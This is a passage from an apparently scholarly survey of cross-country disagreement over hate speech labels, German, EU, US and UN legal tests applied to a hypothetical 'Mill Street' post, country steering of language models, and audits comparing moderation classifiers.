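In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) extended the comparison beyond English by translating the captions of 300 memes from English into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled every meme. All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes. The United States and India agreed on only 67%, compared with 79% for random mixed groups, and this 12-point difference is larger than any corresponding difference in CREHate.

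They also tested five models that can read images, varying the language and the way the memes were presented. In 42 of 50 combinations, the models' answers were closest to the American labels, whatever the language of the meme. Asking the question in another country's main language made little difference, so a developer who wants a model to apply Indian standards can't get them just by writing to it in Hindi.

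### Moral values in 21 countries

The largest of these studies measured offensiveness, not hate speech. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated 40 items on a five-point scale. The 4,554 comments were in English and came from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets. At least three people from every region rated each comment. The researchers chose many comments that Jigsaw's own annotators had disagreed about.

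In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), the same researchers analysed the ratings. People in the Arab region gave the highest average rating, 1.19 on a scale that starts at zero. Oceania and a group of East and Southeast Asian countries that included China had the lowest average, 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly.

With so many ratings, even small differences are statistically significant. Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, about eleven times as much as country (2.9%) and region (0.7%) combined. A developer trying to predict someone's ratings would therefore be helped much more by knowing who the person is than by knowing where they live.

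Participants also completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, reward according to merit, authority, loyalty and purity. Only care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) helped explain the differences between regions. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the increase was 0.05. A country's average score had no significant effect, though such an effect is hard to detect with only 21 countries.

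Davani and colleagues also grouped participants by their answers to the moral values questionnaire. One of the six groups was unusually consistent in what it found offensive, but most of the others were no more consistent than the regional groups.

Countries also don't seem to differ along a single scale from lenient to strict. Chinese participants gave the lowest offensiveness ratings in D3CODE, but in Multi3Hate, Chinese annotators called 63% of the memes hate speech, the highest share of any country, while American annotators called 51% hate speech, the lowest. The two studies used different material and asked different questions, and an unusually large share of D3CODE's Chinese participants were between 30 and 50 years old. Still, a developer who read only one of these studies could easily adjust a threshold for China in the wrong direction.

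### Unfamiliar words and events

Better information could settle some disagreements between countries. One meme in Multi3Hate has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German annotators called it hate speech. The caption looks like a holiday greeting to someone who has never heard of what happened in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. The city recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints from that night, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a bitter argument about refugees.

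Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, tested how much background information helps people judge comments from another country. They asked three people from outside Korea whether each of 12 Korean comments, translated into English, was offensive, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The participants matched the Korean annotators' label 22% of the time. GPT-4o then used web searches to write short notes explaining the names, attitudes and jokes in the comments. When the participants judged the same comments again with these notes, they matched 61% of the time.

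That is a large improvement, but it amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 36. Some of it may have come from seeing the comments a second time, since nobody repeated the task without notes. The participants still missed 39% of the labels, so the notes were either incomplete or not enough on their own. GPT-4o improved from 67% to 92% on the same comments.

Labels don't always show when annotators lacked information. In CREHate, only the annotators in Australia labelled a British post containing a slur for Travellers as harmless. They may not have known the word, or they may have known it and considered it mild.

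D3CODE let participants answer that they did not understand a comment. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa, even though the comments were in English and mostly about Western subjects. Some participants in other regions may have guessed instead of admitting that they were confused.

### Different norms

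In Multi3Hate, labels from the United States and China matched on only 42% of the memes about transgender people, below the 50% expected from coin tosses. There were probably only about 20 such memes, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the memes rely on familiar jokes, and it's hard to think of a fact that would lead people in the two countries to agree.

Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why people in the two countries had labelled certain memes differently. In 53.6% of cases, their explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities. Another 31% concerned history, politics, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Translation errors accounted for 5.2%, and the rest were ambiguous. If these explanations are right, better information and translation could settle roughly a third of the disagreements. However,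 the seven were explaining other people's labels, and may have attributed some careless labelling to cultural differences.

Giving annotators the same definition helps only a little when their norms differ. Half of D3CODE's participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. Judgments differed somewhat less between regions in that half, but the differences remained significant. This fits the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines made annotators agree more but a short definition did not.

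Detailed rules could also hide differences in norms between countries. Tonneau and colleagues asked trained annotators to apply Twitter's policy to tweets from several English-speaking countries, and agreement within these samples averaged a kappa of 0.57. The annotators could follow the policy moderately well in each country, but their agreement doesn't show whether people there would have chosen that policy.

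### Different local targets

People in different countries also attack different groups. One post in CREHate complains about "the attitude of Malays being 'holier than thou'". Annotators in Australia and Britain called it hate speech, but those in Singapore, where Malays are a minority, did not. The Australian and British annotators may have applied a general rule against insulting ethnic groups. The Singaporeans, who knew the group, may have seen an ordinary complaint or shared the prejudice.

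The reverse happened with a Korean comment about rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators". Park and colleagues' participants called it offensive because of the words "root out", but the Korean annotators considered it harmless. In Korea, "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule, whom Koreans widely condemn.

An outsider who learns this history can predict the Korean label but may still object to the comment. The participants' accuracy measured only whether they matched Korean judgement, so some who improved may have learned what Koreans think without agreeing. That knowledge would be enough for a moderator enforcing Korean standards, but it would not settle whether hate speech rules should protect collaborators as a group, which is the same kind of dispute as the one over "I hate boomers".

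Local targets also make it hard to build one test for several countries. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test sentences in Southeast Asian languages, inserts the names of different groups into the same templates. Its Indonesian annotators reported that some insults do not translate. They also found that a template's sentiment could change with the group, for example when it mentioned the government. A classifier that gives every version of a sentence the same label could therefore look fair but be wrong about some of them.

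### Chatbots questioned from twelve countries

Chatbots already treat the same statement differently in different languages, but not necessarily because of local norms. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues at a security conference in February 2026, covers more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements translated into 13 languages. The researchers queried the online models through connections in 12 countries and ran the others on their own servers.

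Lipphardt and colleagues counted a reply as moderated if the model refused to answer ("hard" moderation) or if it evaded the statement, added heavy disclaimers or left things out ("soft"). For hate speech, they counted 52.8% of replies as moderated, though only 8.5% were refusals. The soft category is very broad. When a researcher submitted the statement "Gay people are a burden to our society", one model replied that it strongly disagreed and that all people deserve respect. They counted this as soft moderation because the model did not go along with the user, though many people would call it a good answer.

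Across all topics, the models moderated 33.8% of replies in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on little Zulu text and respond more cautiously as a result. German had the highest rate of outright refusals, which the researchers link to stricter regulation. The researchers did not ask Zulu or German speakers to judge the statements, so the study can't show whether either rate suits them. Only 114 of the 1,118 statements were hate speech.

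The differences between locations are harder to interpret. Connections from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. But the OpenAI and Google models were not available there, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moderated the least, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated the most, was available. Russia's higher rate may therefore reflect which companies serve the country.

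Comparing one model across locations avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of replies to statements about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. That order is hard to explain by any country's norms. Some of the difference may also be random, because Lipphardt and colleagues did not repeat each query several times, which they say would have been ideal.

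### Features for a country inside a model

If countries have different norms, a developer might want to remove hate speech differently for each one. The most direct method would be to compute a direction from that country's labels and erase it. As with any two groups of annotators, erasing the American direction would leave information about posts that only Singaporeans condemn. CREHate has only 1,580 posts, so its estimate of each country's direction would also be rough.

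Another option is to use the model's existing representations of each country. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for these representations in Gemma and Llama models using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features. They ran 4,334 statements about the customs, food and institutions of 22 countries through the models and kept the features whose activity was most informative about which country a statement described.

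Some of these features belonged to one country, such as one for Japanese governance, but neighbouring countries shared many others. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil, and the features shared by China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand were mostly about China. When a prompt mentioned no country, 60% of Gemma-2-9B's responses most resembled the profile of the United States or the United Kingdom.

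The researchers then steered the models. They averaged the selected features over a country's statements to get a profile p, subtracted the average profile of the other countries, and converted the result into a direction in activation space:

v = Wᵀ(p_target − p_others)

Here W is the autoencoder's decoder. The researchers added a multiple of v to the activations while the model wrote. Two other language models compared the steered text with text from an ordinary prompt that named the target country. They judged the steered text more faithful to the country in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text more faithful in 24%. Results varied a lot between countries. Steering worked very well for Thailand, but for Egypt it lost to the ordinary prompt unless the researchers combined the two.

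Other studies removed culture-related parts of models. Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, suppressed neurons linked to culture, which lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but left scores on general language tests largely unchanged. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), removing the neurons linked to one culture mostly harmed answers about that culture and had little effect on answers about the other 24.

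Neither study tested hate speech. Removing a country's features would probably be the wrong way to remove that country's hate speech, because the features seem to hold knowledge that a model needs to recognise a local insult. A model without its Korean features might be like Park and colleagues' participants, who did not know what the Northwest Youth League was when a Korean comment mentioned it.

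Steering toward a country keeps this knowledge and looks more promising, but steering toward Japan also moved the text closer to South Korea and China. Yamamoto et al. found that neurons for one culture also support knowledge of related cultures. For a phrase like "pro-Japanese collaborators", a blend of Korean and Japanese attitudes would be worse than no steering at all.

Features that reveal a country may also have little effect on how a model applies that country's norms. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined how three models respond to norms that contradict a country's own, and found features that predicted the response far better than they controlled it. In Qwen, a few features carried most of the signal, but in Llama and Gemma it was spread over many directions, so a developer would have no short list of features to edit.

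Khanuja and colleagues judged their steered models on creative writing and did not test hate speech either. Someone could steer a model toward each country in turn and check whether its verdicts on the same posts move toward that country's labels. This test could not yet cover the largest gap in CREHate, because neither Singapore nor South Africa is among the 22 countries, but it could cover all five countries in Multi3Hate.

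## One post under German, European and American law

A developer who wants a separate definition of hate speech for each country could base each one on that country's criminal law instead of on annotators' judgments. Legislators have already argued over the wording, and courts have applied it to real cases. But criminal law covers only a small part of what people call hate speech, and whether a post is illegal often depends on facts that aren't in its text.

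### Four legal tests

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, breaks the first offence in subsection 1 into three elements:

offence = attack AND suited to disturb the public peace AND protected target

The attack can be incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures. The target can be a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual attacked for belonging to one of these. The offence must be intentional and carries three months to five years in prison. A second offence in the same subsection covers attacks on human dignity through insult, malicious contempt or defamation.

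Subsection 1 once protected only "segments of the population". BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* explains that Germany had to change it because EU law also requires protection for individual members of groups. Von Cossel quotes the same text that the research service of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag (2018), set out in December 2018. Lawyers still dispute whether the law works. Hoven and Witting (2024), in *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung*, proposed a reform because they saw considerable practical problems in prosecuting antisemitic incitement.

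EU Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA requires every member state to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group, or a member of one, defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. This is a minimum, and member states can protect more groups. They can also choose to punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. According to *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022), the minimum does not cover statements about "foreigners" or "refugees" in general, because these groups are not specific enough. In 2021 the European Commission began trying to make hate speech on any ground, including gender and sexuality, an EU crime. This change requires the unanimous agreement of the member states.

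The United States has no comparable offence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a filmed rally about possible revenge against the government. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or crime only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The test is the same whether or not the target is a protected group. American law has separate exceptions to free speech protection for serious threats and a few other kinds of speech, but none for hate speech as such.

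Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the treaty but excluded any duty to restrict speech that its constitution protects. In 2012, experts convened by the UN's human rights office drew up the non-binding Rabat Plan of Action to help courts decide what amounts to incitement. Its threshold test has six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, how widely it spread, and how likely it was to cause harm.

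### Help with packing

Suppose someone posts this on a social network:

"The families in Mill Street have stayed long enough. Let's all go round on Saturday and help them pack."

The post contains no slur or threat and doesn't name a group. If a flood had forced the families into temporary flats in Mill Street and their own homes were now ready, the same post would be a kind offer from a neighbour and would be legal everywhere.

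Suppose the families are Roma and the writer leads a local group whose members broke windows in the street a week earlier. The writer posts the message publicly on a Monday, and followers understand "help them pack" to mean driving the families out.

Section 130 protects the Roma as an ethnic group, and the post can fall under it without naming them. German courts count violent expulsion as violence, so the post could be a call for violent measures. The call is only implied, but according to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, conspiracy stories can fall under subsection 1 when they incite violence implicitly. After the broken windows, the post could easily frighten the families and encourage others to attack them, which makes it suited to disturb the public peace. The defence would argue that the writer was offering to carry boxes. German courts must rule out plausible innocent readings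 before they convict, and the writer's history would help them rule out this one.

The post also seems to meet the EU minimum, since the writer publicly and intentionally incites violence against an ethnic group. Of the six Rabat factors under Article 20, only the mild wording clearly favours the writer. The context is tense, the writer has influence, the intent is hostile, the post is public and the followers have acted before.

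The American test probably protects the post. The writer wants lawless action and may well get it, but Saturday is five days away. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court protected a protester who shouted about taking the street "later", partly because he wasn't calling for imminent action. The fixed date makes the Mill Street post a harder case, and prosecutors might instead charge the writer with making threats or planning a crime. The same words posted on Saturday morning, with followers already waiting at the end of the street, would probably lose their protection under *Brandenburg* too.

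| Situation | Section 130 | EU minimum | *Brandenburg* | Article 20 with Rabat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour helping flooded families | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Hostile leader, Roma families, posted on Monday | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Probably legal | Probably illegal |
| Same leader and families, posted on Saturday with followers waiting | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
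| Hostile leader, refugees from several countries, posted on Monday | Probably illegal | Probably legal | Probably legal | Unclear |
| Unknown writer with 12 followers, Roma families, posted on Monday | Doubtful | Possibly illegal | Legal | Probably legal |

The post's wording is the same in every row. A court could disagree with some of these answers. In the row about refugees, German law goes further than the EU minimum because refugees can count as a section of the population. In the last row, the writer may be as hostile as the leader but has almost no audience.

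Real cases show that mild words can be illegal and violent words legal. The online law journal HRRS reports that a former chairman of the far-right party Die Rechte was convicted of incitement and insult over a post calling the head of a Jewish community a "frecher Juden-Funktionär" (roughly, "insolent Jew functionary"), together with a call to boycott Jewish organisations. His constitutional complaint failed. The court said the effect of the words had to be judged in context, including Germany's history.

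Von Cossel gives an example of the reverse, a post that used a derogatory nickname for ethnic Germans, described them as subhuman and called for their extermination. Von Cossel finds that it meets two elements of section 130, because it calls for violence and Germans are a protected national group. But it does not meet the third, being suited to disturb the public peace, because a large majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. Von Cossel calls this a contested borderline case. The same post might well be illegal in a member state that did not require a disturbance of public order.

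### Why the direction misses what the court needs

A language model that reads only the Mill Street post computes the same activations whoever wrote it. A probe on those activations therefore gives the post the same score in all five situations, and any yes-or-no answer based on that score must be wrong in some of them. A more flexible classifier would have the same problem, because its input would also be the same.

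The algebra of erasure shows what a researcher would remove. Write x for a text, h(x) for its activations and Z for the court's verdict, which is 1 for illegal and 0 for legal. Let p(x) be the share of occasions on which that text is illegal. Averaging over all the occasions on which people use each text gives

E[h(x) Z] = E[h(x) p(x)]

and therefore

Cov(h(x), Z) = Cov(h(x), p(x))

LEACE depends on the label only through this covariance, so it would compute the same eraser from the verdicts as from the shares p(x), as with real and predicted votes. If one in ten uses of the Mill Street post is illegal, LEACE treats every use as one-tenth illegal. The neighbour and the leader differ only in Z − p(x), which has zero covariance with anything the model computes from the text alone, so LEACE has no trace of this difference to erase.

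A developer could write the missing facts into the prompt, and the activations would then depend on them. This would help a moderation system that has a record of who posted a message, when, and to how many people. It would help less with intent and likely effect, which a court has to infer from evidence that a platform seldom has. A chatbot has even less of this information. If a user asks it to write a friendly message about helping some families pack, it has no way to determine who will post the message or which street the user has in mind.

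### Turning law into labels

Zufall and colleagues nevertheless tried to turn the Framework Decision into yes-or-no questions that annotators could answer from a post. Annotators decided whether the post referred to a group or to someone as a member of one, whether race, religion, origin or a similar ground defined the group, and whether the post incited hatred or violence against the group or member. A post counted as punishable if all three answers were yes. The researchers left out the optional requirement about public order because only a few member states use it.

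In a trial with 156 invented German posts, public prosecutors agreed well with one another about what section 130 prohibits. Laypeople given only the text of the law agreed very little, but the series of questions improved their agreement with one another and with the prosecutors.

Two laypeople answered the questions for all 1,000 German posts in the dataset, and a lawyer answered them for 101. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.52 and 0.70 on whether a post mentioned any target group and whether it incited either hatred or violence, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether it was punishable. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. However, when hatred and violence were measured separately, kappa was 0.56 to 0.74 for inciting violence and only 0.00 to 0.39 for inciting hatred. The annotators therefore had most trouble with the element closest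 to the everyday idea of hate speech, though few posts were labelled as inciting hatred, which also makes a low kappa more likely.

Very little of the material was illegal. Under 1% of the 425 tweets from an existing collection of abuse and insults were punishable, and only 13.5% of the 157 posts that volunteers had written to look like incitement. Some of the volunteers' posts attacked groups, such as women, that the EU minimum doesn't protect. After a legal expert had settled the disagreements, Zufall and colleagues counted 40 punishable labels and 966 others. Volunteers had written about half of the punishable posts.

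A classifier trained directly on the "punishable" label found 28% of the punishable posts and reached an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.07 for random guessing. Separate classifiers for each question, with their answers combined, found 43% and raised F1 slightly to 0.42, but more of the posts they flagged were legal. The classifier for incitement to violence did fairly well (0.72), while the one for incitement to hatred almost completely failed (0.11).

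In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues used eleven definitions from Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial and territorial human rights codes, and the policies of five social networks. Ten law students labelled posts "violates", "does not violate" or "unclear". At least three students judged each post, and the label was decided by majority vote. Of 488 posts from existing collections of toxic and hateful text, only 22 violated any definition, and another 28 were unclear. In one post labelled hateful in an earlier dataset, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to a person "who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues classed this as discrimination but not hate speech.

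They had too few violations, so they asked the students to edit harmless posts until they broke a rule, for instance by replacing an insult like "jerk" with a slur. This is a practical way to get more examples, but it also strengthens the link between slurs and illegality in the data. A direction learned from such data would probably respond to the slur and miss the Mill Street post.

GPT-4 did best, with an F1 score of 41.4 out of 100 averaged equally over the three labels, compared with 22.6 for random guessing. Its score rose to 92.5 when every post counted equally, mainly because nearly all the posts were legal. Its explanations were sometimes badly wrong. It once cited the law against advocating genocide for a post that described women as replaceable objects.

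Legal training doesn't remove disagreement either. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology and European law to judge 100 English tweets under Greek, Italian and British law. Crowdworkers had already labelled all the tweets hateful.

| Law | All three would prosecute | Two would | One would | None would | Kappa between pairs |
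|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.30 to 0.61 |

The tweets attacked women and immigrants, but Italian law leaves out gender, so many attacks on women fell outside it. Other disagreements came from facts missing from the tweets. Two of the three experts saw no clear racial motive in "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". The third considered the date, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the Mexican border, and thought the tweet could be prosecuted. One of the experts was a master's student and another a doctoral candidate, so experienced prosecutors might agree more, as they did in Zufall and colleagues' trial.

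Korre and colleagues also had models predict how many of the three experts would prosecute. The best fine-tuned models were off by 0.54 experts for Greece, 0.44 for Italy and 0.48 for the United Kingdom. Always guessing the best single number would have given errors of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.68, so the models had learned something, but not much. Two larger language models, Qwen2 and Llama 3, were off by more than one expert when given no examples. Adding the text of the law to the prompt helped in three of six comparisons and hurt in the rest.

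### Splitting the offence into elements

Von Cossel tested six newer models on 868 of Zufall and colleagues' posts on which both laypeople had agreed. In the simpler version, each model classified a post as punishable or not under section 130(1). In the other, it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each element, with short legal notes, and an ordinary program combined the answers with AND and OR. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were illegal according to the labels, and recall is the share of illegal posts that the model flagged.

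| Model | Precision, asked directly | Recall, asked directly | Precision, elements split | Recall, elements split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| OSS 120B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

When asked directly, the models caught nearly everything illegal, but about two-thirds of what they flagged was legal. They often flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which a different subsection prohibits. Von Cossel blames training data in which toxic text is far more common than illegal text. In DeTox, another German dataset, toxic text outnumbers illegal text by about nine to one.

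Putting all the elements and notes into one long prompt did not fix this, so the improvement seems to come from asking the models each question separately. But a single wrong "no" on a required element is enough for the method to classify a post as legal, which may explain why GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the illegal posts.

The labels are also easier to match than a court's verdict because they follow Zufall and colleagues' decision tree, which omits public peace. The test therefore probably can't show whether a model judges that element correctly. A lawyer labelled a separate set of 102 posts and judged nine of them illegal. GPT-4o with split elements found eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five others. Von Cossel also works for the company that sells the method.

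*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) tests models on other offences, namely insult and defamation under German law. Adding concrete legal information and worked examples to the prompt improved the results, but how the examples were chosen made little difference. Current models are stronger than most of those in these studies and may apply legal elements better, but they still can't determine the writer's history from a post that doesn't contain it.

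### Illegal content and platform rules

A platform can remove the Mill Street post without a court convicting its writer. The EU's Digital Services Act sets out what platforms must do about illegal content, but it does not define illegal hate speech. It treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or any member state's law that is compatible with EU law. The Framework Decision binds governments, not users, so in practice national laws like section 130 determine whether a post is illegal.

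When a user reports a post, the platform has to assess it. A platform that knows about an illegal post and fails to act quickly can become liable. If it removes a post, it must give the writer reasons. The writer can complain to the platform and then turn to an independent dispute-settlement body. Von Cossel points out that platforms and these bodies have to make difficult legal judgements about huge numbers of posts under tight deadlines. The Act has applied in full since February 2024, including to companies outside the EU that serve users there.

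Because the Act relies on national law, the same post can be illegal in one EU member state and legal in another. The version of the Mill Street post about refugees is probably illegal in Germany, but it could be legal in a member state that protects only the groups named in the Framework Decision.

Much hateful speech is legal in all of these countries, and platforms decide under their own rules whether to allow it. The Digital Services Act requires them to state those rules clearly and to consider users' rights when enforcing them, but it largely leaves the content of the rules to the platforms. In the United States, the constitutional limits on censorship bind the government, not private companies, so a platform can remove a post even if its author could not be prosecuted for it. Berezin and colleagues observe that it is not inconsistent for the law to protect a sentence that a platform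 bans.

Platform rules differ from criminal law in whom they protect and how severe an attack must be. In Luo and colleagues' collection, some of the five platforms also protected veterans or people with a serious disease. A developer who says a model follows "the law" on hate speech has therefore not explained how the model handles most hateful text.

The Act was designed for services that carry content their users supply, and it fits text written by a chatbot less well. If a chatbot drafts the Mill Street post and a user publishes it, the platform clearly has to deal with the post. It is harder to say what the chatbot's developer should have done, because nobody had posted anything when the chatbot wrote the draft.

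### Blocking by country or changing one model

Platforms can handle conflicting laws by hiding a post only where it is illegal. In 2012 Twitter blocked the account of a banned neo-Nazi group, Besseres Hannover, for users in Germany and left it visible elsewhere. A chatbot provider could similarly check where a user is and apply that country's filter to the model's output.

Erasing a direction from a model or training it to unlearn hate speech changes the answers for every user. Suppose two countries each prohibit 10 out of 100 posts, and six of these are the same. With separate filters that work perfectly, users in each country lose only the 10 posts their own law prohibits. A single model for both countries can avoid all 14 prohibited posts, but then users in each country lose four that are legal there. Or it can avoid only the six that both countries prohibit, and produce four illegal posts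 in each. Both errors grow as the developer adds countries with different laws.

Blocking also limits the reach of bad laws. If a government bans criticism of the state religion as hate speech, a local filter applies the ban only in that country, while a change to the shared model would apply it everywhere. A company can remove a filter in minutes when a court strikes down the law, but it may have to retrain or replace an edited model.

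Users can get around a local block by disguising their location, and someone in Mill Street is not much safer if the writer's followers read the post through a foreign connection. Courts sometimes want a post removed in other countries too. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide. The Digital Services Act now requires authorities to limit the territory their orders cover to what is strictly necessary. Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code* shows that German law can also reach some content from abroad once it is available to the public in Germany.

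Filtering by country also requires a classifier for each country's law, and the studies so far suggest that such classifiers would make many mistakes. The provider would have to choose between blocking a lot of legal text and missing some illegal text, though it could make that choice separately for each country. Developers who publish a model's weights can't rely on country-specific filters, because anyone can run the model in Berlin or Ohio without them. Whatever the developer removed from the model, or left in it, is the same in both places.

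## Moderation audits: identical sentences, different verdicts

A provider that filters a model's output needs a classifier, and several companies sell or give away ready-made ones. Researchers have tested many of these classifiers from outside, in moderation audits that record what each one flags. Whether a given sentence is flagged depends heavily on the classifier.

### Seven systems and 1.34 million sentences

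Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: two dedicated moderation services (from OpenAI and Mistral), four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Jigsaw's Perspective API.

The test sentences came from a factorial design, which combines every option for one part of a sentence with every option for the other parts. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Some sentences ended there, and others continued with one of 70 additions, which ranged from mild hostility to calls for extermination. (The paper's total of 958,500 hateful sentences implies 54 phrases, since 2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500.) About 379,000 positive and neutral sentences, such as "All [group] are great people", brought the total to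 1.34 million.

Only the group changes between sentences, so nothing else in the sentence can explain a difference in score. However, the sentences are artificial and lack the coded language found in real posts. The groups included Muslims, women and veterans, as well as Nazis, "woke people" and many slurs used as names for groups.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Mistral Large 0.797, with the other three in between. The table shows the averages for two of the groups.

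| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | Not given |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Chance explains little of this disagreement. Fasching and Lelkes ran ten different prompts ten times each on the four general models, and each model's verdicts were almost perfectly consistent.

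Some of the differences may be deliberate. OpenAI's service gave its lowest score to "woke people" and its second highest to Christians. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), OpenAI defines hate by characteristics such as race, gender and religion, and its list does not mention political views. Under that definition, one would expect a large gap between the two groups. Fasching and Lelkes also define hate speech by protected characteristics, so many of the sentences about "woke people" may not be hate speech by their own definition.

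Scores were more consistent for race and sexual orientation than for education or for interest groups such as animal rights activists. The standard deviation was 0.194 for sexual orientation, 0.231 for race, and 0.311 for both education and interest groups. Part of this is an effect of the scale, because scores near the top have less room to vary. If scores between 0 and 1 have an average of m, their standard deviation can't exceed

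√(m(1 − m))

That limit is 0.38 for sexual orientation, where the average was 0.822, and 0.50 for interest groups, where the average was 0.500. The actual spread was 51% of the limit for sexual orientation and 62% for interest groups, so a smaller difference remains.

Slurs may account for some of the rest. Five of the eight terms for sexual orientation appear to be slurs, and the systems largely agreed about the worst slurs. The standard deviation across the seven systems was only 0.09 for the most severe anti-Black slur, but above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. So the systems may agree more about certain words than about protecting gay people.

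### What a score of 0.5 means

The scores in these comparisons measure different things. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services score confidence that a text contains prohibited speech. Fasching and Lelkes asked the general models to rate severity from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "moderate hate speech" and 10 meant extreme. A mild but unmistakable insult to an ethnic group could therefore score high for confidence and low for severity. Perspective scores toxicity rather than hate speech.

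The systems also turn scores into decisions differently. Mistral's service flagged text that scored above 0.629, and OpenAI's cut-off seemed to be about 0.40, so if both gave a post 0.5, only OpenAI would flag it. In the general models, the cut-off moved with the group. Claude flagged nearly every sentence with the most severe anti-Black slur, however low the rating. Mistral Large flagged sentences about Christians at around 0.4 but needed more than 0.6 for slurs against Black people. (It often refused to score sentences with slurs at all, so its figures for those are less reliable.)

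The systems do not all rank sentences in the same order, so a developer cannot reconcile their scores by converting one scale into another or changing the cut-off. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02. When a positive sentence contained a slur against Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, and those of OpenAI's service were between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude's scores seem to depend on the slur, and OpenAI's on the sentiment of the rest of the sentence.

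Two systems can also flag similar shares of texts but disagree on which ones. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful answers in general, the classifiers Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of answers. Agreement (kappa) between ShieldGemma and each of the others was only 0.47 or 0.48. At those rates, either of the other two would pass roughly 40% to 50% of the answers ShieldGemma flagged.

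Newer models also disagree. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that pairs of models, including GPT-5.4-mini, a Claude Haiku model and a Gemini model, gave the same verdict on 63% to 88% of items. Some of that disagreement is probably instability. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of a model's verdicts.

### Hate that systems miss and harmless text that they flag

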